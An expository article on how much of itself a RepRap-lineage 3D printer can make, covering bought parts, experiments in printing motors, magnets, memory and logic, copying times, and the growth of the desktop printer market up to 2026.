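Sells had already made a crude alloy head that laid Wood's metal, which melts at about 70 °C, into channels in a printed part. But to reach 94%, he counts the control boards as self-made once the printer can lay their tracks. His thesis elsewhere lists the chips, resistors and capacitors on those boards among the parts that the machine would not make until the "far" future. Most of each board would therefore still be bought, so 94% is too high even if all three heads work.

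Sells made both forecasts conditional on RepRap's volunteers concentrating on self-manufacture, but the volunteers mostly worked on other things. When Jones and colleagues described Mendel nearly two years later, the printer was half as heavy and had a larger printing area, but it still made the same share of itself, and its print head for several materials was unfinished.

### Snappy and Dollo

Garth Minette, a hobbyist and web developer in California who publishes as RevarBat, took the original goal more literally and began designing a printer called Snappy in 2014. Hackaday, a website for people who build their own electronics, reported in 2015 that 73% of the printer could be printed from his files, but didn't say how this was measured. The figure was probably a share of the number of parts, since the RepRap wiki's *Snappy* page lists version 1.1 at 72% by that measure, though others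 have repeated it as 73% by volume.

Snappy reaches this level by doing without most of what Darwin's builders bought:

- Its frame consists of small printed pieces that snap together, which removes the threaded rods and nearly all the fasteners. This also gets round a problem of size, since a printer of this type cannot print anything as long as its own frame. Snappy is about half a metre across and prints objects up to 185 mm wide.
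- Printed gears running along printed toothed racks replace the belts and pulleys.
- Printed rails replace the smooth steel rods on which Darwin's moving parts slide.

Version 1.1 still used two metal screws to lift the print head. Minette replaced them with printed gears and racks in the next version, and Snappy RepRap's *v2.0 Home* describes the result as working but wobbly. He fixed most of the wobble in version 3 by moving the lifting motors to the bottom of the towers and adding stabilising rails, according to Snappy RepRap's *v3.0 Home*. RepRap wiki's *Snappy 3* lists this 2018 design as 79% printed, counted by parts.

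Snappy has so few screws that its percentages don't depend on leaving fasteners out of the count, as Darwin's does, but they are still easy to raise. Adding printed cable chains, which are strings of links that keep the wires tidy, takes version 1.1 from 72% to 79% and version 3 from 79% to 85%. Version 1.1 has 23 bought items, counting the wiring and the controller as one item each. For those items to fall from 28% of the total to 21%, the chains must add about 27 links, which they do without changing what the builder has to buy.

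Measures based on the amount of plastic have a similar weakness. A Hackaday reader pointed out that adding ten times as much plastic in useless parts would make Snappy about 96% self-printed. Snappy's printed share by cost seems to have fallen while its share by count rose. The wiki gives a material cost of $85 out of $292 for version 1.1 and $40 out of $216 for version 3. If the material cost is the cost of the plastic, as it appears to be, the printed share fell from 29% to 19%.

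The number of motors gives a better idea of how much the machine depends on parts it can't make. Darwin has four, one for each direction of movement and one to feed the plastic. Snappy, which makes more of itself than any other printer in this line, has five in every version with a published parts list.

Printing the rails can also reduce accuracy. Darwin's head moves accurately because its steel rods are made straight and smooth in a factory, and each new Darwin gets new rods from the same source. In Snappy, ridges on a printed rail can affect everything the printer makes, including the rails for the next one. In ASME's *Making a Self-Replicating 3D Printer*, Minette expects each generation of parts to be slightly worse than the last, and says that metal rails would remove several inaccuracies. Snappy RepRap tells builders to print a test piece on the parent first and enter the amount of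 slack in the design file, which then adjusts every part to fit. This should stop size errors from accumulating, but it won't remove ridges from the rails.

Dollo, a design by Benjamin Engel and his father, followed the same approach. It replaces belts with racks and gears, and threaded rods with a printed corkscrew mechanism. *The Dollo 3D Printer Can 3D Print a Replica of Itself*, published before the Engels began raising money from the public, lists only the motors, the electronics, the heated part of the print head and 16 screws as bought parts, but gives no percentage. Dollo can also print its own extension pieces, so an owner could enlarge the printer after building it.

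### What the designs still buy

The items that still have to be bought are much the same across designs. The table sorts them by why a plastic printer can't make them.

| Bought part | Main obstacle | Why a plastic printer cannot make it |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Material | They need conducting wire, magnets and a magnetic core |
| Chips | Complexity | They contain very large numbers of microscopic transistors |
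| Wire | Material | Ordinary printing plastics do not conduct electricity |
| Heater | Material, temperature | A resistance wire has to run hotter than the plastic it melts |
| Nozzle | Temperature, precision | It must stay solid while plastic melts inside it, and needs a clean hole about 0.5 mm wide |
| Sensors | Material, complexity | Temperature sensors and optical switches use semiconductors |
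| Power supply | Complexity, material | It combines semiconductors with wound wire and magnetic cores |
| Metal rods and rails | Precision, material | They have to be smooth, straight and stiff |

Some designers have removed the rods, but no other item on this list, with the loss of accuracy that Minette describes. Some belts can now be printed. *Can You 3D Print a 3D Printer?* (Douglas and Bertasius, 2024) describes a printer called the Mulbot that has printed lifting screws and belts printed in rubbery plastic. The RepRap wiki's *Category:Vitamin*, the project's own list of vitamins, includes fasteners, grease, steel rods and the electrical parts, but predicts that all the structural and mechanical parts will eventually be printable.

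The nozzle is harder to print because it would melt if it were made of the plastic that flows through it. A plastic with a higher melting point would help only if the printer could melt it too, which would require a nozzle that withstands the higher temperature. Sells and Minette both suggest resins that harden by a chemical reaction. A printer could in principle deposit such a resin as a liquid without heating it, and the hardened nozzle would not melt in use.

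A printer with a body of ordinary plastic also cannot make itself a more heat-resistant body without help from a different machine. Voron, a volunteer group that publishes designs for high-performance printers, warns in its *Sourcing Information* that heat-resistant plastics such as PEEK must be printed in an enclosure heated to 100–130 °C. Most of a Voron, including all the printed parts, the motors and the belts, would fail before reaching 100 °C.

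Sells offered at least a suggestion for nearly every part, but for the heater's wire he wrote only "Unknown". Chips are even further away. Experimenters have printed simple motors and logic, but Douglas and Bertasius expect practical printed chips to take decades.

### How long a copy takes

Darwin builds about 19 ml of part an hour. At that rate, its 1,200 ml of printed parts would take

1,200 / 19 ≈ 63 hours,

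and Mendel's 1,110 ml would take about 58. The first real copy took 100 hours, which works out at 12 ml an hour. Darwin sometimes had to pause to let a layer cool or to wipe its nozzle, and the simple division ignores this. It also ignores failed parts. Anyone estimating copying time from a printer's rated speed should probably add at least half again.

| Printer | Printed parts | Printing time | Assembly |
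|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 1,200 ml | 63 hours calculated, 100 reported | 20 hours |
| Mendel | 1,110 ml | 58 hours calculated | Not given |
| Snappy | Nearly 2 kg | 100–130 hours, a Hackaday reader's estimate | 2.5 hours |
| Dollo | 1 kg | 18 hours claimed | Not given |
| Voron 2.4 | 1.9 kg | Over 200 hours | 20–40 hours |

The Voron times, like Darwin's 100 hours, come from an actual build. CNC Kitchen's *Building a VORON 2.4 R2 in 2022 (LDO Kit)* reports them for parts printed on a Prusa MK3. Dollo's 18 hours is its designer's figure and assumes a wide 0.6 mm nozzle. To print a kilogram of PLA, about 800 ml, in that time, the printer would have to lay down about 45 ml an hour without stopping, which is three times Darwin's rate and demanding but plausible.

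Printers have since become much faster. When Tom's Hardware tested the Prusa CORE One, the software set a flow of 26 cubic millimetres a second for one common plastic, or about 94 ml an hour. At that rate, Darwin's 950 ml of plastic would take about ten hours to print. Detailed parts print more slowly, but a person with a fast printer may now spend longer assembling a Darwin than printing it. If so, faster printing would do little to shorten the copying cycle unless assembly also became faster. Snappy's short assembly time may be as useful for copying as the high percentage of itself that it prints.

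None of these times includes making the bought parts.

### What current printers make of themselves

Hackaday dates the decline of self-replication as a goal to around 2011, when money entered the field and makers began competing on profit. But there was pressure to print less before then. By the start of 2009, another RepRap developer, Ian Adkins, had redesigned Darwin's printed parts so that a laser cutter could make them more cheaply from acrylic sheet. A Darwin built that way has no printed structural parts, although it can print them for another Darwin.

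Among today's open designs, Voron keeps most of the original idea. The Voron Design's *Sourcing / Buying FAQ* lists 0.7 kg of printed plastic for the smallest model, the V0, and 1.9 kg for the V2. The Print It Forward scheme supplies these parts to people without a suitable printer. Volunteers print them on their own Vorons and charge for plastic, energy and wear, so one Voron helps to produce another.

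The rest of a Voron comes from suppliers. The 2.4 has an aluminium frame, and its recommended bed is cast aluminium because other common alloys warp after repeated heating. Its moving parts run on steel rails. Voron's designers rejected factory-made plastic sliding bearings from Igus because the bearings stick during very small movements and fit too loosely. Home-printed bearings would be unlikely to satisfy the designers either.

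Prusa Research, a Czech company whose founder was a RepRap developer, still runs hundreds of printers that make parts for new ones. Several parts of its CORE One, which Tom's Hardware reviewed in 2025, are printed in a carbon-fibre plastic blend, but the frame is a steel shell and the screen has an injection-moulded case. Prusa says the newer CORE One+ also has an "all-steel exoskeleton".

Neither Voron nor Prusa gives a self-made percentage for these machines, so they cannot be compared exactly with Darwin, but mass gives some indication. The CORE One weighs 22.5 kg. If it contained as much printed plastic as Mendel, that plastic would be about 5% of its mass, compared with 16% of Mendel's. To reach 16%, it would need about 3.5 kg of printed parts, nearly twice as much as the largest Voron. The self-made share has risen from Darwin's 48% to around 80% by count in a few designs that aim for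 it, and has very probably fallen in the commercial printers that descend from RepRap.

Douglas and Bertasius doubt that the share of its own parts a printer makes will rise again in mass-produced machines. Injection moulding makes plastic parts more cheaply in large numbers, and printing 70–80% of the components makes a printer somewhat less rigid and its prints somewhat worse. Even Prusa's factory doesn't rely only on printers making parts for their own model. Tom's Hardware reported that older MK4S printers were making most of the CORE One's printed parts, with CORE Ones gradually joining them.

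## Experiments: printing motors, magnets, memory and logic

RepRap builders still buy nearly all the electrical parts of their printers. Several groups have tried to print these parts, and most have concentrated on the motor, which Ellery called the linchpin of self-replication. A motor needs a conductor for its coils, a magnet for the coils to push against, and a way to switch the current.

### Conductors

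The plastics used in 3D printing don't conduct electricity, so manufacturers mix in metal or carbon particles to make conductive filament. The most conductive filament on sale still has 3,480 times the resistivity of copper, according to *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication* (Minnick, LaRocco and colleagues, 2025).

This matters because heat limits how much current a coil can carry. The heat is I²R, where I is the current and R is the resistance, while the coil's magnetic field is proportional to I. If two coils have the same shape and lose heat equally well, the current each can take is proportional to

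1/√ρ,

where ρ is the resistivity of the conductor. The table applies this to four printable conductors, using resistivities from Minnick and colleagues and from Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*.

| Conductor | Resistivity (copper = 1) | Current for the same heat (copper = 100%) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best experimental materials | 2.5 | 63% | Often need more heat than the surrounding plastic can stand |
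| Fused solder paste | 14 | 27% | Melts easily, and thin traces break |
| Liquid gallium–indium alloy | 17 | 24% | Leaks at room temperature |
| Copper-filled filament | 3,480 | 1.7% | Overheats at low power |

Ellery and colleagues tried the copper-filled filament in a disc-shaped rotor. At 3.4 volts, the tracks carried only 0.2 amps but already had hot spots. The motor was supposed to run at 12 volts, which would have produced about 12 times as much heat and melted the plastic. They concluded that such filaments are suitable for data signals but not for power.

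An MIT group had earlier printed coils with this kind of filament (Cañada, Kim and Velásquez-García, 2024, *Three-dimensional, soft magnetic-cored solenoids via multi-material extrusion*). According to Ellery and colleagues, a printed coil of this type can carry up to 60 milliamps and produce a field of up to about one gauss, roughly twice the Earth's.

Brian Minnick developed the solder-paste conductor in his bedroom while at school in Virginia. In his science-fair talk *A Self-Replicating 3D Printer* (2021), he says he first added bits of fine wire to a commercial filament, which improved its conductivity by only 50%. Conducting polymers and solder wire also failed. He then tried solder paste, which contains tiny globules of solder. A syringe on the printer lays down the paste, and a hot-air gun or an oven fuses the globules into a solid trace. His first version had about 1/60 of the resistivity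 of the best commercial filament, and the 2025 version has 1/242.

### Minnick's solenoid and motor

Minnick and colleagues used the paste to print a solenoid, a coil that pulls on an iron core when current flows through it. For comparison, they made a coil of the same shape from solder wire. Both had 24 turns and a resistance of 1.4 ohms. They sent 5 amps through each coil for half a second and filmed how high the core jumped. On average, the printed coil gave the core 108 microjoules, enough to lift one gram by about 11 mm, and the solder-wire coil gave it 99 microjoules.

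The second coil was not a commercial product, although Minnick and colleagues describe the result as parity with commercial solenoids. The two coils were almost certain to perform alike, because they had the same shape, number of turns and current, which determine a coil's field. The experiment does show that a printed coil can carry 5 amps, 130 times the current in earlier experiments.

A commercial solenoid of the same size would have many more turns, because copper wire can be 0.1 mm thick, while the printed traces are 0.8 mm wide with 0.4 mm of insulation between them. Minnick and colleagues tried thinner traces, but these often broke as the paste fused.

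The motor has three printed coils of 42 turns each and a set of store-bought permanent magnets. Sliding contacts called brushes switch the current from coil to coil as the motor turns, so the magnetic force keeps pushing it round. The motor reached 657 revolutions per minute (rpm), faster than the 483 rpm of a small commercial motor. Its stall torque, the load at which it stops turning, was 88 gram-centimetres, or 17% of the commercial motor's 515.

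The low torque is less of a problem than the power consumption. At 29.4 volts and 3.85 amps, the motor draws 113 watts, almost twice as much as the whole Mendel printer. A brushed motor delivers the most mechanical power at about half its top speed and half its stall torque. In standard units, the stall torque is 0.00864 newton-metres and the top speed is 68.8 radians per second, so the most it can deliver is about

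½ × 0.00864 × ½ × 68.8 ≈ 0.15 watts.

About 0.1% of the electricity becomes motion, and nearly all the rest heats the motor. Still, the motor's output of 0.15 watts might be enough for a slow printer. With suitable gears, and ignoring friction, the motor could push Darwin's print head at its usual 50 mm a second with a force of 3 newtons, about the weight of 300 grams. A printer with four of these motors would draw about 450 watts if they all ran at full voltage.

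### Other printed motors

According to Ellery and colleagues, every earlier motor that its makers called "3D-printed" was only partly printed. RepRap Ltd's design is an example. Fabbaloo's *Bowyer Developing 3D Printed Electric Motor* lists 14 neodymium magnets, coils of wire and three magnetic sensors among the motor's unprinted parts. When RepRap Ltd published the design, it warned that it didn't yet know whether the motor worked.

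Ellery and colleagues wanted every part of their motor to come from some form of 3D printing. They printed the shaft, bearings and bolts in PLA and the rotor in PLA filled with iron particles. Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed the magnets. For the coils, they cut ribbons from copper foil with a Cricut, a hobby cutting machine. Narrower ribbons broke during winding, so they used ribbons 5 mm wide. These left room for only 17 turns on each pole of the rotor, compared with 95 on one of their earlier rotors, which was wound with ordinary wire.

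The finished motor ran at about 700 rpm, but Ellery and colleagues judged it "too inferior for practical utility". They report a "no-load" torque of 0.1–0.2 newton-metres, which is hard to interpret because a motor's useful torque is what it delivers to a load. Making the motor also required three printing methods and careful hand assembly.

They then checked whether the coils were to blame by taking apart a commercial motor and building a copy with a printed rotor and printed magnets, but with the same wire gauge and number of turns as the original. The copy reached 54% of the original's speed. With the commercial motor's own magnets, the printed rotor ran faster than the original. Speed alone doesn't show how much a motor can drive, but the results suggest that printed rotors are adequate, printed magnets are somewhat worse than bought ones, and printed coils are the main weakness.

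Ellery and colleagues suggest getting round this by drawing metal wire through a series of dies. That would probably work, but the system would also have to make the wire-drawing machine.

The best figures for a printed rotary motor come from Ellen Yi Chen Mazumdar's laboratory at Georgia Tech. NovaCentrix's *Research Highlight* reports that one of the laboratory's motors produces up to 7.62 millinewton-metres of torque per amp and has a maximum efficiency of 28.2%. Minnick's motor produces about 2.1 millinewton-metres per amp at stall. The Georgia Tech group has used its motors to drive a water pump, a paddle-wheel boat and a walking robot, which is much better evidence of usefulness than a spinning shaft. NovaCentrix sells the silver ink in the coils, so it has an interest in presenting the work well. The laboratory did not print the permanent magnets, and the devices also contain ready-made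 electronic components.

### MIT's linear motor

Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García (2026), in *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi-Material Extrusion*, describe a motor whose coils and magnets were made on one printer. They modified a commercial machine to print five materials: an insulator, a conductor, a soft magnetic material, a hard magnetic material for permanent magnets, and a flexible material for springs. Its four extruders handle filament, pellets and ink. The conductor is an ink because inks conduct best, and it has to harden at a temperature that won't damage the insulator.

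MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines* reports that the motor took about three hours to make and its materials cost about 50 cents. It also says the platform could print electric machines in a single step, but the motor took more than one. Cañada and colleagues printed coils, magnets and springs, put them together in what they call "straightforward assembly", and then magnetised the magnets.

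An electric current in the motor's coil pushes and pulls a magnet supported by a printed spring, so the magnet moves back and forth rather than rotating. It moves furthest at 41.6 cycles a second, the frequency at which the spring naturally vibrates, because each push then adds to the last. Even then, it moves only 318 micrometres, about a third of a millimetre. The Snappy printer makes objects up to 185 mm wide, so its print head has to travel nearly 600 times as far.

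A ratchet could in principle turn a series of short strokes into a long movement. At 41.6 strokes a second, each 318 micrometres long, a print head would advance about 13 mm a second, a quarter of Darwin's speed. This assumes the motor can vibrate just as far while moving the head, which is unlikely for such a weak device. Its coils produce a field of only 2 millitesla, although this is some 20 times the field Ellery and colleagues give for the earlier filament coils.

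Lengthening the stroke with more current would also be hard. Electronic Design's *Multimaterial 3D Printer Creates Entire Electric Motor “On the Spot”* (2026) explains that the magnetic force is proportional to the current, while the force needed to bend the spring a long way rises with the cube of the distance. With a steady current, doubling the travel would therefore take eight times the current and produce 64 times the heat. A softer spring would help, but a print head needs a motor that can keep turning. The MIT group lists a fully printed rotary motor as future work.

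### Magnets

Printed magnets consist of magnetic powder in a plastic or glue. The ones Oak Ridge made for Ellery's motor were 65% neodymium alloy by volume, in nylon. Ellery and colleagues report that magnets made this way outperform conventional injection-moulded ones, though they were not as good as those in the commercial motor. Making them requires refined rare-earth powder and a separate magnetising machine, in which a bank of capacitors sends a short, strong pulse of current through a coil around the finished part.

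Minnick and colleagues used cheaper ingredients, magnetite (a common iron ore) and PVA glue. They injected the mixture by hand into printed cubes 2 cm wide and dried them for 12 hours in a food dehydrator, with a purchased neodymium magnet on either side to align the particles. The strongest mixture produced an average field of 64 gauss, while MIT's printed magnets reached 710 gauss.

They had hoped that such magnets could store data, as magnetic tape does, but they didn't achieve working magnetic memory. By their estimate, telling a one from a zero reliably requires the magnets' fields to vary by no more than about 5%, and the fields of the strongest group varied by about 26%. They calculated their density figure of 5,468 bits per gram by assuming they could record data as tightly as early magnetic tape did.

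### Steering motors with a punched strip

A printer normally relies on a microcontroller, which it cannot print. Minnick took inspiration for an alternative from 19th-century street organs, in which holes in a moving strip determine which notes play.

His controller pulls a plastic strip past a set of printed switches at a constant speed. In each switch, a flexible arm containing conductive material closes a circuit wherever the strip has a hole. Each row on the strip encodes one movement of the printer, and the height of the row determines how long the movement lasts. Every motor has ten columns, four for its direction and six for its speed.

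Each speed column connects a resistor of a different value, and the six together give 64 combinations. The resistors take some of the supply voltage, so the motor turns more slowly. They waste power because they carry the same current as the motor. At half speed, the resistors and the motor each have half the voltage, so they use equal power. At a quarter of full speed, the resistors have three-quarters of the voltage and use three times as much power as the motor. Minnick and colleagues reduce the loss by adding another resistor in parallel with the motor, but they still call the loss a major limitation.

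Minnick and colleagues tested the system with 47 control sequences for the motor and solenoid, and 44 finished without anyone intervening. They blame the other three on problems feeding the strip.

Accuracy is a more serious obstacle. Voltage only limits the speed of a brushed motor, and the actual speed depends on the load, as a reader of Hackaday's *The Most Printable 3D Printer Yet* (2025) pointed out. In one test, the motor's speed varied by 12 rpm either side of 657, or about 1.8%. If a motor runs 1.8% too fast during a 100 mm movement, the print head ends up 1.8 mm past its target. Mendel could position its head to within 0.1 mm. The strip cannot detect the error, so the next movement starts from the wrong place.

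Stepping motors move in fixed increments, so they would avoid much of this. Minnick and colleagues suggest them as a future improvement, but say they chose a brushed motor because other designs would require a microprocessor.

### What a printed program weighs

Minnick and colleagues measured how much information the strip can hold by converting eight samples of G-code. The samples averaged 17,672 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes, which is enough for perhaps 80 movements. The strips weighed 10.8 grams on average, giving a density of 1,639 bits per gram. A megabyte of G-code would therefore need

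8,000,000 / 1,639 ≈ 4,900 grams

of plastic. It would contain perhaps 35,000 movements, and a single detailed part can need more than that. The strip would be almost 200 metres long and weigh more than four times as much as all the printed parts of a Mendel. At Mendel's 15 millilitres of plastic an hour, it would take about 11 days to print.

A second design, "bump memory", stores each instruction as 72 bits, with a small ridge for each 1 and a gap for each 0. It is about eight times as heavy as the strip for the same G-code, so a megabyte would weigh about 40 kg. It also needs a microcontroller to read. In a test of 500 instructions, Minnick and colleagues found six errors, mostly in the numbers that specify positions and similar settings. At that rate, a program of 35,000 movements would contain about 420 errors.

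The 272-billion-bit description of NASA's lunar seed factory would weigh about 166 tonnes if stored as punched plastic, more than the 100-ton factory.

A strip also cannot contain the instructions for printing itself. Each row describes only one movement, but printing a row takes several, so the instructions for printing a strip are always longer than the strip. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the strips would shrink with each generation and lose information. A machine that punched a new hole wherever the old strip had one would avoid this, because it would copy the strip directly, as von Neumann's machine copies its tape. In his 2021 talk, Minnick mentioned strip duplicators as something his controller could run, but he didn't describe a working one.

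For most purposes, buying the chip would make more sense. A microcontroller and a memory card weigh a few grams, can replace many kilograms of plastic strip, and can control stepping motors without wasting power in resistors. Avoiding chips is worthwhile only for someone who wants full closure or expects the supply to stop. Motors are more useful to print because they are harder to stockpile.

### Whether Minnick's printer has copied itself

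In the abstract for his science-fair project, Minnick wrote that "100% of components have been printed" and that they had been combined in a working proof of concept. By April 2025, Hackaday had found a video of a single moving axis but no documentation of a complete working printer. That October, Minnick and colleagues wrote that the printer could now make every component needed to build another.

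Their results don't support this. They bought the magnets for the motor, and they list resistors and the power supply among the parts that still come from outside. They conclude that full replication "awaits integration of heating elements and power systems". They also used a commercial Bambu Lab printer for at least some of the work. They have shown that a desktop printer can make several working electrical components, which is more than earlier RepRap designs achieved, but not that it can copy itself.

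They also report one experiment in which printed parts appear to have made a simple gear. They encoded the instructions in bump memory, and they say that printed switches read them and printed motors carried them out. If so, it would be the first time printed controls and motors had made a part. But elsewhere in the paper, they say that bump memory cannot work without a microprocessor, and they describe reading it with an Arduino, a small commercial circuit board. They don't explain how the gear experiment could have worked without a microprocessor, and they give no dimensions for the gear, so it is hard to know how much the printed parts did.

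The hot end, where the plastic melts, is another unfinished part. Minnick printed one from PEEK, a heat-resistant plastic. According to Hackaday, heating PEEK for long enough after printing raises its melting point by about 110 °C, so a treated nozzle might melt fresh PEEK and print another nozzle. But when Hackaday wrote about it, the nozzle had extruded only PLA, which melts at a much lower temperature.

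The hot enclosure that PEEK needs would also be a problem for the rest of the machine. Minnick said that a biopolymer made up 95% of the printer, and PLA, the usual one, softens at about 60 °C. The printer's frame and motors would have to sit outside the enclosure or be made from something else.

Hot ends are usually made of metal, which cheap printers can't print. Another Hackaday reader joked that you could print one on a metal-powder machine costing over $500,000, or make a better one with a $300 milling machine and $20 of tools. Ellery's group is trying to bring metal printing closer to desktop methods by developing a way to print an aluminium–zinc alloy, which melts at about 400 °C, onto silicone plastic that can withstand 400–450 °C. The group also plans a single machine that will extrude silicone, fuse aluminium powder and smooth the results with a milling head. This machine could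 address the problem of conductors too, but it was still under development in 2025.

### Logic without silicon

A printer might also make the switches for a processor. In *Semiconductor-free, monolithically 3D-printed logic gates and resettable fuses*, Cañada and Velásquez-García (2024) printed logic gates from ordinary PLA filled with copper. 3D Printing Industry reports that they got the idea while working on printed coils, when they noticed that a large current sharply raised the material's resistance. The resistance fell again when the material cooled.

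A narrow trace of this material can work as a switch. It conducts when cool and largely blocks the current when hot, and these switches can be combined to carry out logical operations. The trace can also serve as a fuse that resets itself. The researchers think that heat pushes the copper particles apart and also changes the plastic from a crystalline to a disordered state. In an account from MIT, one of them calls this "our best explanation" but says it doesn't explain why only this combination of materials behaves this way.

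The gates must be slow, because the trace has to heat up and cool down each time it switches. The time heat takes to spread through a layer is roughly d²/α, where d is its thickness and α is the material's thermal diffusivity. For a trace 0.4 mm thick and a typical plastic, with α at about 10⁻⁷ square metres per second, this gives

(0.0004)² / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.6 seconds.

The actual switching time depends on the design, but is likely to be nearer a second than a millionth of a second. To move its head at 50 mm a second in steps of a tenth of a millimetre, a printer must send each motor 500 pulses a second. Thermal switches of this size would be hundreds of times too slow even for that, while silicon transistors can switch billions of times a second.

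A trace made by a plastic printer is also a large fraction of a millimetre wide, so even a simple processor with a few thousand switches would be large. The processor would also use a lot of power, because every switch works by heating up. Cañada and Velásquez-García acknowledge that their devices don't perform as well as chips, and Velásquez-García told 3D Printing Industry that the aim was not to replace chips. The gates might be useful for simple jobs, such as turning off a heater when a current gets too high.

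Researchers have also printed transistors by other methods. *Additive Manufacturing of Electrical Machines and Electronic Devices*, a later MIT thesis by Cañada Pérez-Sala, lists them among recent demonstrations. A single transistor is still far from a working microcontroller, which needs thousands of transistors or more, all connected correctly.

### Printing at a smaller scale

A printer that made chips would need much finer control than any RepRap has. Vik Olliver, who assembled the first RepRap child in 2008, has been working on a machine called the RepRapMicron that prints microscopic objects. All3DP's *RepRap Pioneer Returns With a DIY 3D Printer That Hits Micro-Level Precision* describes a demonstration where the machine wrote "Hello World" so small that the audience needed a magnifying glass to read it. Olliver had also made a resin shape about 300 micrometres across, and he said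 the hardware cost "a couple hundred bucks".

This is impressive precision for the price, but the demonstration produced resin shapes, not circuits. A modern chip fits millions of transistors into the area of that 300-micrometre shape. Making them also requires very pure silicon and precise control over the impurities added to it, which a finer nozzle or needle would not provide.

One of the RepRapMicron's developers, commenting on Hackaday's article about Minnick, gave a different reason for wanting fully printed machines. As long as a printer uses bought motors and rods, it can't be much smaller than those parts. If it could print all its own parts, its designers could shrink it and then perhaps use it to print microelectronics. Shrinking the printer might also shorten its copying time, since smaller machines can in theory process their own mass faster.

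So far, the printed components don't shrink well. Minnick's traces become fragile below 0.8 mm, and his motor already has too few turns. MIT's linear motor might be a better match for a tiny printer. Its travel of 318 micrometres is too short to move a RepRap's print head, but it is slightly more than the width of Olliver's resin shape. However, the motor reached its full travel only while vibrating, and a printer would need it to hold still at chosen positions.

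## Field record: how desktop printers multiplied

Bowyer expected RepRaps to multiply because owners would print parts for other people's machines. Desktop printers did multiply, very fast at first, and people now buy millions of them a year. But factories now make nearly all of them.

### From four machines to 4,500

At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps, and commercial printers had made the plastic parts for all of them. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 4,500 machines existed two and a half years later. That is

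log₂(4,500 / 4) ≈ 10

doublings in 30 months, or one every three months.

Nobody could count the machines directly, because anyone could download the designs and build one without telling the project. Sales of electronics kits gave a minimum of 3,000, since some builders made their own electronics. Using this minimum instead of 4,500 hardly changes the estimated doubling time, but the starting date affects it more. At least 100 machines existed by September 2008, so the first few doublings took less than two months each and the later ones about four months or more.

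Erik de Bruijn's master's thesis, *On the Viability of the Open Source Development Model* (2010), included a survey of 386 people in the RepRap community and gave a longer doubling time of six months. At that rate, four machines would have become only 128 by the middle of 2010, so his figure cannot describe the whole period. It may describe the end of the period, when growth had slowed.

A bigger problem is that the 4,500 include RepStraps, printers that cannot make much of themselves but can print the parts for a RepRap. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many there were. Leaving them out might not change the arithmetic much. If only 450 of the machines were RepRaps, their number would still have doubled about every four and a half months. But this would not be a replication rate either, because some RepRaps got their plastic parts from RepStraps or commercial printers, and one father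 and son made theirs out of wood instead. Measuring replication would require knowing which machine made each RepRap's parts.

The first copy took about 100 hours to print, so a Darwin that did nothing else could have printed about 20 sets of parts in three months. The number of printers only doubled in that time, with factories supplying some of the new machines, so printing speed did not limit their growth. Each new machine also needed a few hundred euros' worth of bought parts and somebody willing to build it.

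### Kits, MakerBot and Prusa

RepRap owners soon began trading printed parts. Wade Bortz, a Canadian, was the first to sell a complete set to other builders, two people in Toronto who gave him a case of beer for it. Companies including Bits From Bytes in Britain and MakerBot in New York also began selling RepStrap kits with laser-cut parts.

Zach Smith, a RepRap developer, founded MakerBot with Bre Pettis and Adam Mayer in January 2009. Bowyer and his wife provided $25,000 of its first $75,000 in funding. When demand for kits exceeded supply that year, the company offered to pay MakerBot owners to make parts for future MakerBots with their own machines. By March 2011 it had sold about 3,500 kits. At a steady rate, it would have sold about 2,300 by the middle of 2010, or about half of the estimated 4,500 machines. Sales were probably rising, which would make the real share smaller, but kits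 clearly contributed a lot to the early growth.

MakerBot then moved away from RepRap's principles. Investors put in $10 million in 2011, and in April 2012 the company pushed Smith out in a dispute partly about open design. That September it announced it would not share the mechanical design of its new printer. Stratasys, whose machine had printed the parts for the first Darwin in Bath, bought MakerBot in June 2013 in a deal worth $604 million. In 2016 MakerBot stopped manufacturing in New York and contracted the work out. Its market share was falling by then, and in 2022 it merged with a competitor, Ultimaker.

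RepRapPro, a British commercial arm of the RepRap project, closed on 15 January 2016, blaming a crowded market for low-cost printers. Its Chinese branch continued to operate.

Josef Průša, the RepRap developer who founded Prusa Research, kept closer to the original idea. He published a simplified Mendel in 2010 and a sturdier design, the i3, in 2012, and his company began selling the i3 as a full kit in 2015. By October 2021 the company had 600 printers making plastic parts for its new printers. This "print farm" is probably the closest any business has come to Bowyer's scheme, since printers make parts for printers and people assemble them. But the company moulds some of the plastic parts to speed up production, and its 2023 model has a cast aluminium frame. Most of the farm's output goes to customers, so the farm grows only when the company decides to enlarge it.

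### The factory-built market

One factory in Shenzhen now makes more than 100,000 printers a month, according to 央视财经's *出口暴涨116.6%！国产“新顶流” 全球爆单* (2026), a Chinese state television report. At that rate, it takes less than a day and a half to make as many printers as Jones and colleagues thought existed worldwide in 2010.

Chinese customs figures are the best guide to the total, because most of the world's desktop printers come from China. *Asia AM Watch*, a column on the trade website 3DPrint.com, reports that exports rose from about 535,000 printers in 2017 to 5.03 million in 2025, though they fell in 2022. A small share of these are industrial machines. Almost two million of the 2025 exports went to the United States and nearly a million to Germany. China exported another 6.81 million in the first ten months of 2026, 95.3% more than a year earlier, according to *85.9%、681万台，出口量质齐升！3D打印产业“加速跑”开辟应用新空间*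 (2026), on the same broadcaster's website, 央视网.

The table compares the growth rates implied by these numbers.

| What was growing | Period | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepRaps and RepStraps in existence | Early 2008 to mid-2010 | 4 | 4,500 | 3 months |
| MakerBots sold to date | March 2011 to June 2013 | 3,500 | 22,000 | 10 months |
| MakerBots sold to date | June 2013 to April 2016 | 22,000 | 100,000 | 16 months |
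| Chinese exports per year | 2017 to 2025 | 535,000 | 5.03 million | 2.5 years |

The last row gives yearly sales, not machines in existence, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, growth slowed a great deal as the numbers rose, as one would expect of a product that is reaching its buyers. If the population of 2010 had kept doubling every six months, there would have been about ten trillion printers by the end of 2025. Exports nearly doubled in 2026, the fastest growth for some years, because factories expanded. The Shenzhen plant had just moved to a new building with almost three times the capacity.

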